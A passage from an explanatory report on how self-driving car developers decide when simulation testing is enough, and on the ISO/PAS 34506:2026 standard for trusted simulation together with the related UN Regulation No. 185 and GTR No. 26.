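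The companies decide when to stop testing by combining requirements, coverage, collision and success rates, distance driven and engineering judgement. Time and money also influence the decision. One practitioner treated official certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard. Another organised the evidence into a structured safety argument but still found it hard to define "safe enough". Song and colleagues found no generally effective solution to this problem or to failures that nobody can reproduce.

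### Standards and regulation

In November 2026, Highways News reported on ISO/PAS 34506:2026 in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The International Organization for Standardization wrote it to give manufacturers, test organisations and authorities a common way to judge whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. It qualifies an environment at three levels:

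- **Performance:** how the simulation environment performs.
- **Development:** the process by which its makers developed it.
- **Use:** how testers use it.

The experiments above support separating use from performance. A simulator that predicts braking well can still give misleading results when used to judge a camera network. Qualification also can't guarantee that each verdict is correct, so engineers will still need to repeat some simulated tests on a track, including passes as well as failures.

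The standard supports two recent sets of United Nations rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN Regulations set conditions for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before its maker can sell it. Global Technical Regulations also involve countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States. According to Highways News, both require manufacturers to provide safety evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests, and to show that the test environments are credible and fit for purpose. Manufacturers can use the ISO standard to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

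Highways News mentions no requirement in any of the three documents for formal properties or a particular coverage measure, but a short news report could easily omit such details, so this is weak evidence about the full texts. The requirements it describes would not prevent a manufacturer from using temporal logic and coverage measures as part of the evidence. The report also quotes a policy lead at Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, who hopes the standard will develop further to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods". This suggests that the first edition does not fully cover them, and world models may be among the methods it leaves out.
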